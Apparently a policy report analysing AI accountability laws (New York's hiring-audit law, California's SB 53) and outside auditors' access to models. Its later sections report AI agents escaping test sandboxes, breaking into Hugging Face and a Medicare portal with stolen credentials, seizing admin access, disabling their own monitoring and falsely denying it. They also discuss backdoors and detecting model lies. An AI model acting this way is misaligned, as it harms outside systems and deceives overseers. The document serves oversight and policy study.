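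A longer search found more audits but did not remove the uncertainty. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had spent hundreds of hours collecting 44 reports, which covered 116 audits of particular tools and positions. They found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, over 98 percent of those companies used applicant tracking software, but the law does not cover all such software. The researchers could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 with one from 2024. Some employers had posted the new audit at the old web address, so anyone who had not saved the previous year's results could no longer see them there.

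### What the published reports conceal

The audits are hard for job seekers to find. The city keeps no central collection, and employers put their reports in page footers, FAQs and downloadable files, often among privacy notices and diversity statements. The Cornell students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average and still often failed to find anything within the half hour. None of the 18 audit reports that Wright and colleagues gathered included enough explanation to help a job seeker decide whether to apply. The law does not require auditors to mention that a lower ratio is worse.

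Wright and colleagues analysed reports containing 386 impact ratios, nine of which were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of their audits. The two results are hard to compare because the first is a count of ratios, the second is a share of audits that can each contain many ratios, and the later collection was much larger. We can't judge from either result how fair New York's hiring tools are, because employers chose which audits to make public.

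Missing data make the ratios less certain than they look. In 83 percent of the audits, the tool had assessed some applicants whose race or sex the auditor did not know, and auditors leave such people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far this could move a ratio. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* further applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere between these limits:

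s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 20 people applied without giving their sex. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 120 = 0.33 and their impact ratio 0.67. If all 20 were women whom it selected, the ratio would be 1. The published ratio would be 0.8 in both cases, so readers can't tell from it whether there was a clear disparity or none.

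Across the audits that disclosed the number of unidentified applicants, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on this calculation. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, because the unidentified applicants will rarely all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the identified applicants, the share fell to 28 percent.

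For tools that give scores, the rules require the auditor to compare the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score of everyone in the sample. Few employers advance exactly half of their applicants. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women. If 52 men and 48 women score above the median, the women's impact ratio is 0.48 ÷ 0.52, or 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 14 men and 6 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.06 ÷ 0.14, or 0.43. The audit can ignore the employer's cutoff, even though it matters most to applicants in this example.

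An employer's published audit may contain little or no data from its own hiring, because auditors may pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Where too few real records exist, auditors may use "test data", as 16 percent of the reports did. In one such audit, a random number generator produced the scores of imaginary applicants. Such results have no obvious connection with how the tool treats real people.

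These failures stem partly from the rules rather than the auditors. Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to gain access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### What applicants can do with the information

An applicant who has found and understood an audit still needs some way to act on it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's note for its clients, describes a right to "opt out" by requesting another selection process or an accommodation. For most people this is only a right to ask, since, as Wright and colleagues explain, the employer need not grant the request unless another law requires it, for example because the applicant has a disability.

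Applicants can also decide not to apply, but they then lose the chance of a job, whereas a diner who avoids a restaurant with a C grade loses only a few minutes. The next employer may lease the same tool, or it may rely on human reviewers. The law does not require anyone to measure those reviewers' bias, so the applicant cannot tell whether they are a better alternative. An employer with hundreds of candidates for each post is also unlikely to notice that a few have stayed away, or to learn why.

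Notices can deter the people they are meant to protect. Wright and colleagues cite a field experiment by the economists Leibbrandt and List in which equal opportunity statements in job advertisements reduced applications from minority job seekers. Nobody has shown the same for notices about automated tools, but lawmakers should not assume they are harmless.

Applicants can still complain to the city. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's public web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists three things to report: an employer used a tool without the required audit, did not post the summary, or did not give notice. The list does not include a bad result. Local Law 144 also does not let applicants sue, though they might use a published ratio in a discrimination case under another law. Under Local Law 144 itself, applicants have no control over the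 tool and can at most prompt a check on whether the employer met the audit, posting and notice requirements.

### Two complaints in two years

Because DCWP mainly waited for complaints, enforcement depended on people who could rarely tell that anything was wrong. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP received two complaints about automated hiring tools in that period, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026).

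So few complaints could mean that few employers broke the law, or that complaints were not reaching DCWP. The Comptroller's staff tested the second explanation by calling 311, the city's telephone line for complaints, about automated hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75 percent of the test calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt recount in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one operator advised the caller to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The low count is therefore almost no evidence of whether employers complied.

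DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies itself and identified one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the independence of the companies' bias auditors, the data and how the results were posted. No court has tested these findings, and several may involve the same company. Still, the gap is too wide to be explained by minor differences in interpretation. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help with technical questions.

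DCWP took the 32 companies from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so its review excluded employers that had posted nothing. Those employers' silence is the main puzzle of the law, and this way of choosing companies meant that an employer could reduce its chance of scrutiny by posting nothing.

Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the agency rarely used it. The Comptroller's view seems better, since the agency reviewed 32 companies without waiting for complaints about them, though the law could have stated the power more plainly.

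DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources meant it relied mainly on complaints. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement, the agency accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer filing instructions, better tracking and more technical help. It declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. The accepted changes should help people who already know that something is wrong, but the agency will still learn little about employers that publish nothing.

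### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP has since become more forceful. Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over as commissioner early in the year, and the mayor gave the agency more money and staff. The law firm WilmerHale, in its November alert *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), tells companies to expect tougher investigations and to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief reported in October that Levine's AI strategy stresses enforcing existing laws (*As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*).

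It is less clear whether this has reached Local Law 144. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law. The Comptroller's review described enforcement as rare and without follow-up, so the agency may have taken some minor steps out of public view. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* still warned employers not to mistake "quiet enforcement activity" for low risk. No fine or court case under the law has become widely known since the Comptroller's report. A larger budget and a determined commissioner make a fine or court case more likely, but so far the threat of enforcement rests on the agency's actions in other fields, such as pricing and subscriptions.

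The city's legislators have responded mainly with measures that produce more information. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. Hoodline describes a separate bill for a new office that would run a complaint portal, issue advisories and recommend enforcement to other agencies. The portal could fix the faulty intake of complaints, but the office could only recommend action, and Local Law 144 would still not prohibit tools with poor results.

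### Effects that did not depend on applicants

The law has had some effect. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it uses automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply. The researchers think the law is most likely to work this way, by making employers measure their tools, discuss the results internally and ask whether they need the tools at all. That could happen even if no applicant read an audit. This is an argument for mandatory testing, but it rests on a few employers' accounts, and nobody knows whether the human reviewers who replace a tool are fairer.

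The published audits also reached readers who were better equipped than job seekers to use them. Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union collected the audits, and DCWP used those collections to choose companies for review. The Comptroller then used the same companies to show how weak that review had been. The information led DCWP to make promises once it reached the Comptroller, which had auditors on its staff and a mandate to examine the agency. There is no evidence that it changed a hiring tool.

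Two other states have since taken different approaches. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell applicants about an automated tool, its purpose and the data it uses. It does not require a bias audit, and legislators dropped a provision that would have made employers state the core reasons for an adverse decision. In Illinois, since January 2026, an employer commits a civil rights violation if its use of AI in employment decisions has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, so it cannot satisfy the law by publishing a bad result and continuing to use the tool. Illinois also requires notice, though as of June the state had postponed its detailed rules on that.

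## Safety disclosure laws for the largest AI developers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires companies that build the most powerful AI models to follow the safety plans they publish. This is stricter than New York City's rule for hiring tools, which lets an employer keep using a tool after publishing a bad audit of it. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a stronger bill, SB 1047, the year before. It would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a working group, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. A California Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026.

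### What developers must disclose

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to train one. Most of the law's duties apply to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

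These duties mainly concern catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover a model that treats job applicants unfairly, however many people are affected.

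| Disclosure | Who makes it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Review at least yearly; material changes published within 30 days |
| Release report on a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | The public | Before or at release |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
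| Critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | All frontier developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours of discovery |

The framework must address ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards for models that reach them, the use of outside assessors, and the risks from models that the developer uses only internally. Developers may redact trade secrets and material whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As far as those concerns allow, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why. They must keep the unredacted text for five years.

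The public sees much less than the state does. California's public records law exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries, on the ground that publishing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report of anonymous, aggregated information about incidents. A journalist has no right to find out whether a particular company reported a particular incident.

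### A plan that binds its writer

SB 53 requires the developer to write a plan describing how it "approaches" each of the ten topics, and to comply with that plan. The law sets no safety standard that a model must meet, and the developer decides its own thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one. The law changes the developer's default decision only if that decision would have broken the plan and the developer doesn't rewrite the plan instead.

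A developer can change its framework without anyone's approval, but it must publish a justification within 30 days. Suppose a framework promises four weeks of outside testing before any release. On 1 March the developer cuts this to one week, on 10 March it releases a model after one week of tests, and on 31 March it publishes the change and its justification. It has met the publication deadline, but whether it was following its framework on 10 March is less clear, because the act doesn't specify whether a change takes effect before the developer publishes it.

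The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption covers only statements, so a developer that breaks its framework through an honest mistake can't rely on it.

A large developer that breaks its framework, misleads the public, or fails to publish or report as required faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For the smallest such developer, one violation would cost at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, although they too must publish release reports and report incidents. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The act doesn't give the attorney general or the Office of Emergency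 Services power to stop a release or order a safeguard, so the state can obtain information and punish broken promises but has no binding control over the model.

Outsiders can seldom see whether a company follows its internal procedures, so the law relies partly on employees to report problems. A developer may not punish or silence staff who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible colleagues. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Others must rely on California's general whistleblower law. If a protected employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also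 run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly reports to officers and directors.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Both laws rely on published frameworks and incident reports. The RAISE Act requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will assess large developers. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to the events of 2026.

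*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. California's experience is therefore relevant to all three states, particularly to whether a developer can be bound by its own plan.

### The complaints about OpenAI's promises

The first public dispute began within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, its internal scheme for classifying dangerous capabilities. The framework called for special safeguards to keep such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The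 Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy, though the company also said it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous.

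OpenAI may have been right about what its staff had meant, but an unclear promise barely constrains a developer that can interpret it in its own favour on the day of release. No court has decided how SB 53 treats such a clause. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny any investigation.

The second complaint, in September, is easier to check. In May OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. Under the framework, the company would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards, the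 safety reports that accompany each release, gave no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. It said the newer framework explains how its existing practices fit specific legal requirements. This answer is reasonably convincing for cyber offence, where the two documents overlap, but weak for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess. SB 53 requires a release report to summarise the risk assessments made under the developer's framework and their results. If OpenAI assessed loss of control as the newer framework promised, it should have published a summary with each model. If it did not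 assess it, it seems to have broken that framework.

If a court agreed and counted each release as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. If it counted each missing tier, the maximum for the twelve violations would be $12 million. The act doesn't define how to count violations. The attorney general has taken no public action on either complaint, and no penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December. Hirst and Hossain, in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, describe the office's plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", so more technical enforcement may follow.

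Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the February case especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of developers, who must only choose a plan, describe it honestly, and change it when necessary. The complaints also suggest that developers have an awkward incentive to make vague promises. OpenAI is exposed over the missing tiers because it specifically promised them, and a company that promised only to "consider relevant risks" would be much harder to catch in a violation.

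### The break-ins of summer 2026

Meanwhile, unreleased models were causing problems outside their developers' laboratories. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Agents running on experimental models had escaped a sandbox, a testing environment meant to be isolated. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers.

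The fullest public account of OpenAI's failures comes from its opponent in court, the California Attorney General's Office. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of coordinated agents. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already left the testing environment. The company says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, puts the alleged scale at roughly 700 attacking agents and 17,600 separate actions.

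The complaint alleges that, in addition to targeting Hugging Face, agents gained access to code databases and foreign government health data, and that swarms of them obtained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems. One agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. OpenAI has told California's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

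Anthropic's incidents had a different cause. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company describes four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta also disclosed a break-in during testing.

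### Why the law did not require a report

California's reporting duty begins when a developer discovers a "critical safety incident". Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that in the state's view the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold. The act's four kinds of incident explain why:

| Kind of incident in SB 53 | The Hugging Face attack |
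|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this causes death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No known harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable, depending on whether the agents deceived OpenAI and how dangerous that was |

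The law therefore doesn't require a developer to report a loss of control that causes no casualties, unless it involved deception of the last kind. Deception also doesn't count if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Anthropic found that its models concealed nothing, so its four cases wouldn't fall into the deception category either.

OpenAI's later disclosures come closer to the threshold for reporting. In October the company reported that agents in internal use had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. One of them falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), though OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence. The developer is the first to judge whether such behaviour materially increases catastrophic risk. It files nothing if it decides that the behaviour doesn't,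 and the public can't see any report it does file.

The act's other parts place only light requirements on unreleased models. A release report is due when a developer makes a model available to others, so a model still in testing has none. The framework must address risks from internal use, and large developers must send summaries of any assessments of those risks to the state, but they design the assessments themselves. The 15-day deadline also starts only when the developer discovers an incident. A shorter deadline would not prevent the delay that occurs when a company's own monitoring fails to alert it to an attack and it learns of the attack from the victim.

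OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack even though SB 53 did not require it to. It had good reason to, since the victim already knew. Nobody can tell how many similar incidents went unnoticed by the victim, and staying silent about any such incident would have been much easier for the developer.

### A lawsuit under older laws

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-ins. The suit came out of an investigation that his office announced in September, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). The front of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, but not SB 53. The suit asks for civil penalties, the surrender of profits from the alleged practices, and a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it works. Penalties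 under the Unfair Competition Law are only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to Headwaters Wire, but a court order could directly require changes to the company's testing and monitoring, which a fine under SB 53 could not.

OpenAI's published promises still matter to the case because a company that had promised nothing would be harder to accuse of deception. The California Attorney General's Office argues that OpenAI misled the public with assurances of secure sandboxes and robust monitoring while failing to follow its own policies. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said the company has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations.

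The investigation also lacked information. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September and says it received public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI describes its dealings with the office as constructive. If a state prosecutor with a subpoena has to sue while still asking for a full list of incidents, a law that lets the developer decide what counts as an incident will probably miss many of them.

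### Reasons to have such laws anyway

The Carnegie report starts from a dilemma: if governments regulate early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for evidence, serious harm may come first. On this view, SB 53 is mainly a way to produce evidence, and its supporters never presented it as a way to control models. Because companies know most about their own models, the law lets them design their safety practices but makes them disclose the results, while public bodies check their claims. The report calls this "trust but verify".

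The statute relies on developers' disclosures, but much of the means to verify them is still missing. The report concludes that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation, make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also treats basic questions as unsettled, such as how detailed a framework should be. The report is well informed but not disinterested. One author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the working group that proposed the approach and has since joined Anthropic, and another contributor now works for the Office of Emergency Services. Still, the events of the summer support the report's view of where the law is weakest.

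A better argument for the law is that it legally obliges developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its framework risked only bad publicity. The Midas Project can now compare a framework with a system card and identify a possible violation that carries a financial penalty. This improves on New York's hiring law, under which outsiders often can't tell whether a duty exists. Enforcement still depends on an attorney general willing to bring the case, and so far no developer is known to have paid anything or changed a release because of SB 53.

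On 21 August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, became the first major AI lab to ask California to strengthen it, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. It would define these as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models can't get around a company's internal controls.

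The proposed definition would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, and it drops the requirement of death or enormous damage. But it would leave out agents that seize administrator access to their own developer's systems, since no third party is involved. The request for stronger internal security addresses that danger but would not make such an event reportable. The definition also may not cover a malicious package in a public repository, unless the package could expose someone's confidential information. A company under investigation has obvious reasons to propose a rule before others write a stricter one, though that doesn't make the rule bad.

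SB 53's own revision procedure does not cover this problem. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The procedure does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, so legislators will have to consider changing it on their own initiative.

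## What access gives auditors and outside evaluators, and what it does not

Under SB 53, California depends on what developers choose to assess and report. Outside auditors can compare those reports with the system itself. An audit is a structured examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria by someone who did not build it. AI companies more often commission an external evaluation, a narrower exercise in which outsiders test one model for dangerous abilities before its release. In both cases, the findings depend on what the outsiders are allowed to see, but access has little to do with the terms that determine what effect those findings have.

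### Four kinds of access

The argument for deeper access goes back to Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. At the time, outsiders who audited the leading private models could do little more than send prompts and read the answers. Casper and colleagues took the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software testing and added "outside-the-box" for information about how a system came to be. The welfare model in the invented city shows what each might uncover:

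| Access | What the auditor gets | What it could reveal about the welfare model |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and sees outputs | Two test applications that differ only in postcode score 62 and 74, so only one goes to an investigator |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | The model is barely more certain about the people it flags than about those it passes |
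| White-box | All internal workings, and the right to retrain the model | The model infers nationality from other variables, though nobody gave it nationality |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Past investigators visited one district far more than the others |

Black-box testing finds failures that are common or easy to guess. It is poor at finding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. If the trigger is a string of eight lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and an auditor who tried a million a day would need more than 570 years to try them all. White-box access lets auditors search for failures much more efficiently by using gradients, which show how small changes to an input would alter the output. They can also study activations, the values a model computes on the way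 to its answer, or retrain the model to see whether safety training has suppressed a dangerous ability without removing it.

A developer that knows the black-box tests can correct the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying fault. Outside-the-box access helps because auditors can see how the developer trained the model and design tests that the developer did not expect.

Developers object that deeper access could expose trade secrets or the model's weights. Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run whatever analysis they like on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* recommends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, partly because it protects secrets and personal data and is easy to standardise. It also offers a framework for deciding when auditors need more. The two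 papers disagree less than their emphasis suggests, since neither treats black-box access as enough for every purpose.

People further from the developer tend to have less access to the system. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) write that internal teams typically have white-box access, trusted third-party auditors grey-box access, and regulators either. Academics, civil society groups and users usually have only black-box access, but they may notice failures that insiders miss because they see the system in ordinary use.

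### Access levels and assurance levels

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but does not define "appropriate". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining it with three levels of access, each of which includes everything in the one before.

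| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training, written reasoning, and filters that evaluators can switch off | System prompt, topics in the training data, a list of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds word probabilities and retraining on the evaluator's own data | Adds settings used in deployment and the methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in ability |
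| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and full access to safety filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal reports | More than 20 business days | Releases that depend on the evaluation |

Even AL1 includes more than some evaluators have received. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the four working weeks in the Code. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they can rarely design new ones or repeat a test that failed. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, though they judged AL2 clearly feasible for developers.

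The labels for levels of access are not yet standard. Charnock and colleagues classify retraining on custom data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues allow fine-tuning only at the white-box end of their scale. An audit report therefore needs to list what the auditors could do.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) grade audits by how much confidence readers can place in their conclusions. At the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information and assess risks across the whole company, including in its security and its internal use of models. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for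 the leading developers, and say that nobody can yet carry out the two highest levels. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits, but they are candid about how far current audits fall short.

### Detecting lies: a worked example

More access helps some audits more than others. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured how much each of these three resources contributed to different audit objectives. One objective was to tell whether a language model's reply was a lie.

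The researchers used four models with published weights and 24 to 72 billion parameters, and recorded conversations in which a user asks whether a statement is true. A hidden instruction told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. The researchers counted a reply as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judged correctly.

The auditor was a probe, a small neural network that learned from labelled replies and then scored new ones. Goyal and colleagues varied the probe's access, from the reply text to word probabilities and then to the model's hidden layers, one at a time. They also varied the number of conversations and the size of the probe, which stood for computing power. Their measure of success, AUROC, is the chance that the probe gives a random lie a higher score than a random honest reply. Guessing gets 0.5 and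 a perfect detector gets 1. The average results were:

| Access | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer and 100 conversations gave slightly better results than 3,000 conversations without the layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and with 3,000 conversations, a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. An auditor with this objective should therefore negotiate first for the layer nearest the output, then for more conversations. The developer could provide most of the benefit without giving access to the whole model.

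How much access auditors need depends on the model, however. With only the reply text, AUROC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral's model to 0.91 for Google's Gemma. Mistral's model was also an exception to the general pattern, because more data could make up for a lack of access to its hidden layers. A legal standard set by testing one model may therefore require too much or too little access to another.

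A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 replies are lies, and a detector catches nine of them but also flags 5 percent of the honest replies. It raises about 59 alarms, and about 50 of them are false.

The probes did much worse on types of lie that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the type used in training to 0.67 on others. For one type, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one, the probe for Meta's Llama scored 0.49, no better than guessing. Extra access and data sometimes made the probes perform worse, probably because they had learned to detect an instruction to lie rather than lying in general. The tests used benchmark conversations, and another method might do better. Still, an auditor's report that such a detector had found no lies would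 give only weak reassurance about types of lie missing from its training data.

Goyal and colleagues got a very different result when they estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was large enough, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs. For the same reason, auditors under New York's hiring law probably need complete applicant records more than they need access to a tool's internal workings.

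Access mattered most when the developer might be cheating. In a third test, a developer passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however much data they had. Auditors who could see every layer reached an average AUROC of about 0.69, where 0.5 is chance, which is still far from proof.

Auditors also have to use what they see correctly. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a language model write audit reports on 60 passages of AI policy. When the model received evidence from inside another model instead of notes on the passage, it cited more than twice as many pieces of evidence per report. But reviewers' scores for how well the passage supported the reports' claims fell from 4.52 to 3.25 out of 5. When Yoo supplied internal evidence from the wrong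 case, 39 of the 60 reports were largely correct about the policy but seriously misused that evidence. The experiment used small models and concerned written policies, so it is weak evidence about expert human auditors. It does suggest that counting citations is a risky way to judge automated audits.

### Who sets the terms

An evaluator with white-box access may still have no influence over what the developer does. Contracts determine most of what evaluators can do with their access, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms. They add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

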